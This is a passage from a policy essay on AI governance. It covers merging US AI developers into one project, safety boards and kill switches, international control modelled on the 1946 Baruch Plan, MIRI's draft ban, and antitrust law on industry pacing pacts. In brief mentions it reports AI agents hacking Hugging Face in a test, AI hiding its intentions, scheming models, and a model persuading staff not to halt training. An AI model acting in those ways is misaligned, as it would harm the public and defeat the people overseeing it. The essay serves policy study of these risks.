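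Aschenbrenner argues that democratic institutions have restrained armies for centuries and are more reliable than company boards. This is a strong argument against trusting one chief executive. But it relies on generals refusing illegal orders, and a government might replace those generals with AI. It also leaves out the option of having several companies under one set of laws, which doesn't require trusting a single executive.

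Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that merging would be worse overall, because of the risk from concentrated power. They call this very uncertain and warn that nobody should be confident that merging would be good. They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than which one a country chooses.

Their verdict depends partly on how dangerous they think misaligned AI is. They put the chance of disaster from it below 10 per cent, lower than many people in their field would. Suppose merging removed a fifth of that risk but added three percentage points to the risk of dictatorship, and the two outcomes were equally bad. If the risk from misalignment were 10 per cent, merging would remove two points, fewer than the three it added, but if the risk were 40 per cent, it would remove eight. Two people who agree about the effects of merging could therefore disagree about whether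 to do it because they estimate the risk from misalignment differently.

### Another draw from the urn

The most serious reply to the note uses Bostrom's urn analogy. Building an AGI is like drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are misaligned systems. One misaligned AGI could do more harm than an aligned one could prevent, because people die easily and extortion is easier than protection. If so, having an aligned AGI three months before someone else builds a misaligned one wouldn't help much. The safest policy would be to build as few AGIs as possible and study each one before building the next.

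Merging would leave fewer projects, but each project trains one model after another, and each model can add risk. Suppose every new model carried an independent 5 per cent risk of disaster. Three companies that each trained two models would run a total risk of about 26 per cent, while a merged project that trained ten would run a risk of 40 per cent. Merging reduces this risk only if the merged project trains fewer dangerous models than the separate companies would have, and a project founded to beat China might train more.

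Davidson replied that one good project could also save the others. A company that solved alignment could publish the method, and even one that kept it secret would show that a safe and profitable AGI was possible, leaving the others without an excuse. Strong experimental evidence that ordinary training produces scheming AI would also change how every developer behaved. He conceded that the danger of one bad project might outweigh this benefit once AI could design weapons able to end civilization. The reader who had made the urn argument thought companies would be reluctant to give valuable discoveries to competitors.

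That reader also argued that any regulation strict enough to control the draws would amount to centralization. But the country would still have several developers, and the regulator, like the inspectorate discussed earlier, would have no frontier model of its own to use in a coup.

### A project that only does the first stage

A compromise would merge only pre-training. One public body would train each new model and test it for catastrophic dangers, then supply it to more than five private companies. The companies would adapt it to particular uses and compete to sell the results. The body couldn't charge monopoly prices to the public or spend AI profits on lobbying, and no Western rival would pressure it to rush.

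This arrangement deals well with commercial power but less well with the danger of a coup. The body would always have the newest model first, and in the version Davidson described, it would also develop AI agents for its own research. Its leaders could use those agents before any company had comparable ones. It would also choose its customers, so a government that controlled the body could cut off a company it disliked. Davidson acknowledged that someone would have to work out whether the body's power could be limited.

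Without a merger, Hadshar and Davidson would require a leading developer to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It might also have to sell rivals the weights (trained parameters) of models built with a tenth of the effective computing power. These sales would keep the leader within rivals' reach. Competitors sell to the public because they would otherwise lose customers, whereas a merged project would sell only as long as the government told it to.

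### How far Washington has gone

By late 2026 the US government had not merged the country's AI developers, and Congress had passed no law broadly regulating AI. Aschenbrenner's forecast extends to 2028, so it could still come true.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025, is the closest thing in name to a single national AI project. The order called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", as quoted in *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here*, an enthusiastic investors' newsletter from Banyan Hill. The order told the Department of Energy to work with universities and AI companies on a shared platform for scientific research, which is very different from merging the companies.

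On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", named after his preferred term for AI, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The month before, he had said he would model it on the Space Force, a branch of the military, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The force he announced is closer to a committee. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* says it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the federal government. It will also look for ways to improve the response to hacks and other incidents under existing legal powers. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it won't be a research laboratory.

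The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force will coordinate investigations and prosecutions and protect American AI from misuse by foreign states and criminals. No published account describes either body as having the power to decide who may train a model, so neither is a central controller.

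Ownership could also give the government control over AI companies. The government has taken 10 per cent of Intel and a "golden share", which carries special rights, in U.S. Steel. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and now one of the force's leaders, said in September that he hoped the government wouldn't take stakes in AI companies. "We don't want government to get in the middle," he said, as quoted in BOL News' *Pentagon's Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*.

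Calls to go further come from several directions. On the left, Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) objects to oligarchs controlling what he calls a weapon of mass destruction. His argument starts from pluralism but leads to centralization, since nationalization would move power from a few executives to one administration. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that every major technological revolution brings similar demands for central management.

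Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI want the state involved so that it will take over their legal liabilities. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) reports his remarks but notes that neither Anthropic's Dario Amodei nor OpenAI's Sam Altman has mentioned nationalization. Karp isn't neutral either, because Palantir sells software to governments.

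### Has China merged its developers?

The available evidence suggests that China supervises its AI companies closely but lets them compete. By the count discussed earlier, Chinese organizations released 79 frontier models in 2025, which would be surprising if the government had merged the country's AI developers into one project.

Harris and Harris see signs of a national AI effort in China. In January 2025, China announced an investment of one trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, about $137 billion at the official exchange rate, or $275 billion after adjusting for lower Chinese prices. The AI company DeepSeek reportedly made some employees hand in their passports. Local officials reportedly called headhunters to warn them against recruiting its staff, and would-be investors reportedly had to go through the provincial Communist Party first. These reports date from early 2025, and Harris and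 Harris collected them to argue for an American project. They show a state protecting a valuable company, but they don't show that it has merged the company with its rivals.

### The safeguards a single project would need

A merged project would need to stop when its AI became dangerous and prevent its leaders from turning that AI against everyone else. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to merge, but she describes in detail how a project could meet the first requirement. She sets aside the risks of concentrated power, except to advise that the project's board judge only technical safety, not strategy.

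In her design, Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with the legal power to stop the project. Staff would have to present a safety case before starting to train a large model, after pre-training it, before using it internally and before giving it wider access. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

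Any worried member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once. Only one official would be needed to carry out the request, and that person would have no contact with the model, so it couldn't talk them out of it. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. Separate teams would audit the project and estimate its risks, and staff who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous by having a representative argue their case.

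A single national project has an advantage over competing companies, because no domestic rival could gain by setting a lower standard. But Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet write a full safety case for AI much more capable than today's, so she expects pauses to be necessary. Pauses are hard to reconcile with the goal of being first, which is probably why governments would create such a project. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal in October that "the risk of not being first is high". A board that refused permission for a year would have to resist pressure from a president who believed that.

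Past boards have mostly lacked the power to make binding decisions. The 1945 committee on the atomic bomb could only advise. The board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites can demand access and a reply to its recommendations, but the Energy Department may reject them. The closest model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which makes binding rules for nuclear power stations, but Trump dismissed one of its five members in June 2025.

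Secrecy would weaken the other checks. The Manhattan Project hid its work from most of Congress and from the vice president. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the officials who run an AI project, but senators can't supervise work they aren't allowed to see. Legal protection for whistleblowers would also be uncertain, because no court has decided whether the law covers people who use official channels for dissent.

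Harris and Harris favour a national effort but say that the checks and balances of American democracy "simply fall apart in the face of superintelligence". They recommend studying the nuclear chain of command, but recognise that it isn't a complete model because an officer who controls a missile can choose little more than where to aim it and whether to launch, while a person with a superintelligence can ask it for almost anything. The project would therefore have to approve instructions as well as launches, and might have to forbid anyone from using the most persuasive systems alone. Security would also keep the group in charge small. They accept these dangers because they think a superintelligence under Xi Jinping would be worse. That justifies an American project only if the project would make a Chinese victory less likely.

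They insist that the checks must exist before anyone needs them. But if the Defense Production Act works as Hastings-Woodhouse suggests, a president could start the project by contract while the board was still waiting for an act of Congress. Congress would still control the money, and Aschenbrenner expects the project to need trillions of dollars, so legislators would have real power at the beginning. They would lose much of it once the project could fund itself by selling AI.

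## Would an international authority over AI be safer than a national one?

A national AI project would have all its checks inside one country, where a determined president might remove them one at a time. If several governments shared control, a leader who removed the checks at home would still have to deal with the other governments. The United States offered to share nuclear technology in roughly this way in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs.

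### Owning the atom

In March 1946 advisers to the US State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, part of which Atomic Archive reproduces. The Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world. It would also run the mines, the refineries and the plants that made material for bombs. Countries and companies could still do research and eventually run power stations under licence, using fuel leased from the Authority and treated to make it harder to use in a weapon.

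The advisers rejected a simpler plan under which countries would keep their own plants and inspectors would check them. If a country could lawfully mine uranium for power stations, inspectors would have to find out whether some of it was secretly going into bombs. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, whatever its owner intended. The advisers also expected a body that only inspected to struggle to find good scientists and to miss new dangers, so they wanted the Authority to do its own research, even on explosives. They worried about giving it too much and wanted to leave other research to individual countries where possible.

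The financier Bernard Baruch presented an altered version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original report had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Baruch wanted both ownership and punishment. In his speech, published as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to protect itself after breaking the rules. Punishment had to be fast because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that the speech ended in warm approval, but that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

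The British philosopher Bertrand Russell went further that year, arguing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that only an international government with a monopoly of serious weapons could permanently prevent great wars. He wanted the Western powers to press the Soviet Union to join, even at the risk of war. Russell addressed what to do about a rival that refuses, which advocates of international control often avoid, but his approach would have risked the kind of war he wanted to prevent.

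### Why the plan failed

Washington and Moscow disagreed about who should give something up first. Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, quotes in his telegram *501.BC Atomic/6–2246* the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko's counter-proposal to ban atomic weapons and destroy "existing stores" of them. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign surveyors and hand over its uranium while the Americans still had their bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans might have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Each plan would have put one side in Alpha's position when it tests carefully without knowing what Beta is doing.

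Inspection caused a second dispute. The Soviet Union later offered a plan with inspectors but without international ownership. A 1949 parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand records the complaint that the Americans had insisted on inspection until the Soviets offered it, then considered it less important. This was a little unfair, since the Acheson-Lilienthal report had already said that inspection alone would not work. But the complaint that Baruch's plan "postponed everything essential" was reasonable for anyone who thought the essential thing was getting rid of the bombs.

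Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that agreement was possible or desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe studied the years from 1944 to 1951 in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). In a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), they warn that radical schemes for international control can win broad support that is "tenuous and cynical". A government can gain by praising such a scheme if it expects somebody else to block it.

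The talks lasted until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. A looser system developed instead. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) describes the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, as much weaker than the body Baruch wanted. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and let the agency inspect their plants. They still own those plants, an arrangement the advisers of 1946 thought unworkable. The permanent members of the Security Council also still have their veto.

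The Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked better than those advisers might have expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries could have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. The treaty isn't the only reason, because the superpowers also protected and pressured their allies. Signore Galilei concludes that a single monopoly on a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The nuclear record supports that, but it doesn't show whether partial enforcement would be enough for AI.

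### Two designs for AI

Two recent proposals resemble different halves of the 1946 plan. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* would give one body the sole right to build the most powerful systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for MIRI by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), contains a draft treaty under which nobody could build them.

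| | Baruch's authority | Forethought's project | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | An international body, with no veto to protect violators | The United States alone on ordinary matters, with other founders on major ones | The United States and China, by consensus |
| **Who enforces** | UN members, through penalties fixed in advance | Members, through kill switches and trade bans | Member states, through sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
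| **May it develop the dangerous technology?** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **How its powers end** | No end date | Members renegotiate within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner | When both governments agree |

### A shared monopoly

Forethought describes an international AI project modeled on Intelsat, the organization that several governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and forbid other large training runs in their own countries unless the project approved them. The monopoly would let the project slow down for a few months at a dangerous moment without a rival overtaking it.

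The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Countries in good standing would share 10 per cent, and later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent. The United States could therefore make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as choosing the company, releasing a model or changing the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would need the support of at least five other founders for these, and the other members could not pass any decision without the United States.

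Without that second condition, Washington might be able to make even major decisions alone. Companies could also buy non-voting shares. If they bought 22 of the 23 points on sale and the project counted only voting shares, the American share would be 52 out of 78, exactly two-thirds. Forethought includes the founders' condition in its summary but leaves it out of its draft treaty.

The list of major decisions includes limits on the AI's own rules, so that the AI can't be loyal to one country or person, but the list doesn't clearly cover who may use the newest model inside the project. A president with 52 per cent of the votes might be able to arrange exclusive access, which is one of the routes to a coup described earlier.

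Forethought's physical safeguards may therefore matter more than the votes. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could use kill switches in the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, perhaps using Shamir's secret sharing.

A straight line shows how secret sharing works. Suppose the secret is the number 7, and the line is *y* = 7 + 3*x*. One government gets the point (1, 10), another gets (2, 13) and a third gets (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and read off 7 where *x* is 0. A government with only one point learns nothing about the secret, because a line through that point could have any value at *x* = 0. With a more complicated curve, the scheme could require six out of nine governments to combine their points.

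This protects a stored model. But to use the model, someone has to assemble it on working chips, and the other founders would then have to rely on the kill switches. Forethought admits that the United States might refuse the switches. Its milder alternative would let each founder destroy only the chips it owned, so the United States could keep running the model on its own chips.

Other governments might resist an American leader who wanted to rule. Forethought argued in its earlier note on world government that several democracies are safer than one, since the rest can oppose any that turns authoritarian. It cited a survey in which 64 per cent of people across 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. The figure was still 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project.

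The deadline for renegotiation addresses the fear that emergency powers will become permanent. Forethought thinks people will design a better government for a world with AGI after a few years of living with it and having its help. Intelsat's members did replace their interim agreement, but no country could use communications satellites to dominate the others. Five years after AGI, the majority shareholder might have no reason to bargain. The draft treaty doesn't specify what happens if the members can't agree.

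Countries outside the project would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that the project would respect their sovereignty. China could join later, but not as a founder. China would have to trust that promise even though nobody could punish the project for breaking it, so the project might reassure Canada much more than China. The researcher who wrote the proposal has since become more hesitant about it, partly because he now expects a milder intelligence explosion.

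### A shared ban

Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence until it can be made safe, possibly for decades. Their draft agreement would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval. Within 120 days, signatories would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into sites open to monitoring. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

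Like the advisers of 1946, Scher and colleagues want to spare inspectors from guessing motives, so their draft treats any unauthorized training run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. It also restricts research on better training methods and more efficient chips, because with enough progress a small, lawful run could produce a dangerous system. Research for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

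An Executive Council would control the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and both would have to approve any action. A technical body would run the monitoring and could change the limits for up to thirty days in an emergency. Other countries could recommend amendments but not vote on them. Scher and colleagues defend this as a reflection of who leads in AI. But two governments could rewrite rules that bind nearly all of humanity, and one of them, China, holds no competitive elections.

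The United States and China would each have the kind of veto that Baruch wanted to abolish. If Washington suspected a secret project in China, Beijing could block a special inspection, and Washington could likewise block one in the United States. To get around this, the draft lets any member with credible evidence act without waiting for the Council. That member should try sanctions first, but as a last resort it could sabotage or bomb a data centre, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The Council would then review the attack, though an attacker that sat on the Council could presumably block a finding against itself.

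The draft by Scher and colleagues permits attacks by states that are already strong, rather than creating a world police force. Small countries would have good reason to fear how those states used that permission. The draft forbids members from using such an attack to seize territory or change a government, but a victim would have to rely on the attacker to stop.

A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice. It would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it would still face attack if it later tried to build superintelligence.

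### The objection from cheap computing

The best-known argument that a lasting ban would itself be a disaster is Matthew Barnett's 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would delay advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. He expected even a temporary pause to be extended, because nobody can prove that an AI isn't hiding its intentions. Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out.

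His main point is about cost. He reasoned from an estimate of how much computing a human brain does that people should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10^24 operations, which cost around $1 million at the time. The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Even if a worldwide ban on making computer hardware raised its price elevenfold, ordinary progress could reverse the increase in about a decade.

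Better training methods make the problem worse. Scher and colleagues report that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run that needs 10^24 operations today, the limit of their ban, would need only 10^22 after a little over four years, and nobody would have to ask permission for it. If computing prices also halve every two and a half years, a $1 million run would cost about $1,000 after five years.

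As AI became cheaper to build, a government would have to watch more people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, that some 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and that millions or tens of millions know the basics. A government might monitor the first group through interviews and whistleblowers. To stop everyone in the last group from building AI, it would have to monitor home computers and people's messages to one another.

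Barnett concludes that nobody could sustain such a ban for more than a few decades without something like a global police state. He points to tax havens, which survive because each one profits from refusing to cooperate, and expects AI to be far more profitable. He says countries that refused to join might have to be conquered. As an example of where this could lead, he quotes Bostrom's description of "freedom tags", surveillance devices that everyone would have to wear. He adds that habits of distrust could outlast the ban.

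He doesn't claim that supporters of a pause want this. He says he would prefer a global police state to a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he thought the evidence in 2023 fell far short of showing that one was imminent.

### Can a ban stay narrow?

Barnett assumes that computing and training methods keep improving during the ban. They improve because companies pay thousands of people to work on them, and Scher and colleagues want to stop much of that work. If a ban slowed both kinds of progress to a tenth of their usual speed, the cost would take fifty years instead of five to fall from $1 million to $1,000.

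That answer depends on the ban on research working. Scher and colleagues would begin by restricting funding and publication, reasoning, reasonably, that most researchers want legal, paid jobs. They point out that the United States has kept nuclear weapon designs secret since 1946. It did so without becoming a police state, but a stolen bomb design is of little use without plutonium or enriched uranium. Cryptography may be a closer comparison, because anyone with a computer can use it. The American government restricted it as a military technology until 1996, but strong encryption spread anyway.

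Two of the moratoriums that Barnett lists as having become indefinite, on human cloning and above-ground nuclear tests, count against him because they have lasted for decades without a world government. However, neither cloning nor testing offered a country anything like the wealth he expects from AI. Much therefore depends on how dangerous governments believe AI to be. A tax haven gets rich at other countries' expense, but a country that expected superintelligence to kill its own people too would have much less reason to cheat.

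The nuclear treaties are the usual evidence that rivals can accept limits without a common ruler. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, attributes the failure of Baruch's plan to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and contrasts it with the arms agreements the two superpowers later signed. Those agreements worked partly because enriching uranium needs large plants and stays expensive, while computing keeps getting cheaper. India, Pakistan and Israel still built bombs without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it and built its own. Four exceptions in half a century is a fairly good record for nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence could end human life.

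A ban needs fewer powers than a monopoly. Baruch's authority would have had the sole right to study atomic explosives, and Forethought's project would own the strongest AI in the world. A body that only enforced MIRI's limits, like the inspectorate discussed earlier, would own no such system. Scher and colleagues accept that tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, but they argue that the present course is more dangerous because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. Kant's fear of a universal despotism also applies less to two governments that distrust each other than to one body with its own army.

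But surveillance powers can do harm even without a superintelligence. The Chinese government could use interviews with AI researchers, or records of who owns powerful chips, against its critics, and so could an American one. The danger grows with the number of people under supervision, so a ten-year ban covering large data centres is much easier to defend than a fifty-year ban covering home computers. Barnett himself leaves open whether a brief pause would be a good idea. A treaty could keep the ban short by expiring after ten years unless all its members renewed it, though any one of them could then end the ban by refusing. Scher and colleagues chose the opposite rule, under which the ban continues unless both governments agree to lift it.

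They also suggest possible conditions for lifting the ban, including years of success in alignment research, protection against concentrated power, and a globally monitored project to develop advanced AI that might replace the ban. Such a project would again raise the problems of votes, kill switches and access that Forethought tried to solve. But governments would have had more time to solve them, and if the ban had held, none would already control a superintelligence while they negotiated.

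## When rival AI companies agree to slow down, is it safety or a cartel?

AI companies could also agree among themselves to slow down, without waiting for a treaty. On 12 September 2026 the heads of four of them said publicly that the industry needed to pace itself, and six days later some of their customers sued them.

### From a letter to a lawsuit

The dispute began with a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatories from the leading companies that day, including Amodei. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier", so that the tools would exist before anyone needed them. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

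Most of the signatories' colleagues did not sign the letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a count of 546 names from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or about 10, 3 and 2 per cent of each company's staff, judging by LinkedIn. But the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

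On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued for acting now because AI was speeding up AI research and OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July. He predicted that within 6 to 12 months similar agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he doesn't explain how he got to this forecast from the July incident, which was a test with the safeguards switched off.

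Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, sets out his three steps. First, each company would admit outside evaluators. Anthropic promised to do this even if its rivals did not. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits. Finally, countries including China would make an agreement.

The second step caused the legal trouble. Companies might agree, for example, that a model able to break into software at a certain rate must pass certain tests before anyone develops it further. They might also limit the computing power they use for training, or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei knew competition law might forbid some of this, so he asked the government to mediate the talks "or at least enable" them, by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

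Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support the same day. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Altman said OpenAI would welcome federal rules but didn't need to wait for them or an antitrust exemption to begin giving the public confidence in its safety. He may have meant only that OpenAI could begin with its own conduct.

Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The article notes that the economist George Stigler had answered this half a century earlier by arguing that industries usually acquire regulation because it benefits them.

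Chinese state media thought the plan would protect American companies. China Daily wrote of a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*), and the Global Times complained of "regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). They had some reason to think so, because Amodei wanted the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead over China, partly through tighter controls on chips.

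The customers filed their case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in a federal court in California on 18 September. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the four plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They say the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, making subscriptions worth less. Their lead lawyer says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies control its safety.

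### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids separate businesses from making agreements that restrain trade. The Supreme Court interprets this as banning only unreasonable restraints. A company that slows down on its own does not violate Section 1.

The subscribers therefore have to show that there was an agreement. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements, which may not be enough. In a 2007 case about telephone companies, the Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs must offer facts that suggest an agreement, because rivals often do the same thing for separate reasons. Executives who praise a proposal on the same day have not necessarily agreed to carry it out. A court would be more likely to infer an agreement if the companies then slowed down together.

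A price-fixing cartel lets companies escape the same kind of trap that Alpha and Beta were in. Two petrol stations on one road would both earn more if both charged high prices, but each gains by undercutting the other, so both charge little. Competition law deliberately keeps them in that trap because drivers benefit from the low prices. Supporters of pacing say the AI race is different because it endangers people who aren't customers. But the Act's wording makes no exception for such cases, and courts won't enforce an illegal contract, so even sincere companies couldn't sue a member that broke their pact.

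Judges treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal, or illegal "per se", whatever the justification. They judge most others by the rule of reason, under which the plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendant can reply that it helps competition, perhaps by creating a product that no company could have made alone. The plaintiff can then try to show that a less restrictive agreement would have worked as well. Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pact to slow AI development as an agreement to limit output, which can be illegal per se.

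The Supreme Court considered a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen one of them, so clients couldn't compare prices. The society argued that competitive bidding would tempt engineers to offer low prices and then do careless work, which would endanger the public. The argument for centralized control of AI also starts from the claim that competition leads rivals to cut corners.

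The Court held that defendants may argue that an agreement helps competition, but not that competition itself is unreasonable. It therefore did not consider whether the society was right about the danger. It noted that badly made cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all do serious harm, so an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the Act. Anyone who thinks an industry is too dangerous for competition has to persuade Congress.

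If AI companies defended a pact to slow down only by saying that rivalry makes them reckless, they would be repeating the argument that engineers lost with at the Supreme Court in 1978. The greater danger of AI probably wouldn't help them in court, since the justices refused to weigh danger. It might help them in Congress, since frontier AI has no federal system comparable to the licences and building codes that already governed engineers' work.

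A narrower agreement might fare better in court. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned price competition on every project, and the Supreme Court let it seek permission for a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. AI companies that agreed to test for one dangerous capability could still compete on price and quality. They could also argue that customers who trusted AI more would buy more of it, a kind of benefit that the rule of reason recognizes. So they might find it easier to defend a pact by showing that it was good for business than by showing that it prevented a disaster.

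The Court's suspicion of rivals who agree on safety has some basis. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back devices that reduced pollution, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Rivals who agree on how fast to develop a technology can also hold back its safety.

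### What rivals may do together

A lot of cooperation on safety is lawful. Judges would decide each case on its facts, but the risk rises roughly in this order:

| What the companies do | Risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|
| **One company delays its own model** | None, because there is no agreement |
| **Rivals jointly ask for a law that binds them all** | Very low |
| **Rivals share security flaws and reports of incidents** | Low, if they leave out prices and business plans |
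| **Rivals adopt a common safety test, and each decides alone when to release** | Moderate, and depends on who designs the test and whom it excludes |
| **Rivals agree to limit training or delay releases** | High, and possibly illegal per se |

Since 1961 the Supreme Court has held that rivals may lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors. In a case decided in 1990, lawyers who defended poor people in Washington had legally campaigned together for higher fees from the city. But they had also agreed to take no new cases until the fees rose, and the Court found that illegal per se, although higher fees might have meant a better defence for their clients. By the same reasoning, the July letter is probably safe because its signatories asked a government to act, but an agreement to stop training until the government acted would not be.

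Rivals may also do safety research together. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that register a joint project face the rule of reason, and if they lose an antitrust suit, they pay only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. Holland & Knight calls this protection partial. It doesn't cover promises to do less research outside the project, which would largely make up a pacing agreement.

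The model for sharing information is a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that companies could usually exchange technical details of cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that the same approach could cover flaws in AI models and reports of incidents, but not necessarily the pace of development or the timing of releases. The agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and still hadn't replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*.

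Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, then running the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law was flexible enough and offered to meet any company with concerns. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes similar doubts among members of Congress and smaller technology companies. Neither Congress nor the agencies appear to have granted any exemption by early December.

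The FTC is also investigating the companies. In October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. This is a consumer-protection inquiry into whether they were careless, not an antitrust inquiry into the proposed slowdown.

The lawsuit has moved slowly. SpaceXAI, which Musk owns, tried to separate itself from the other companies and take its dispute to arbitration, and the subscribers opposed this in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI split off. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the companies had made an unlawful agreement.

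### Could each company slow down alone?

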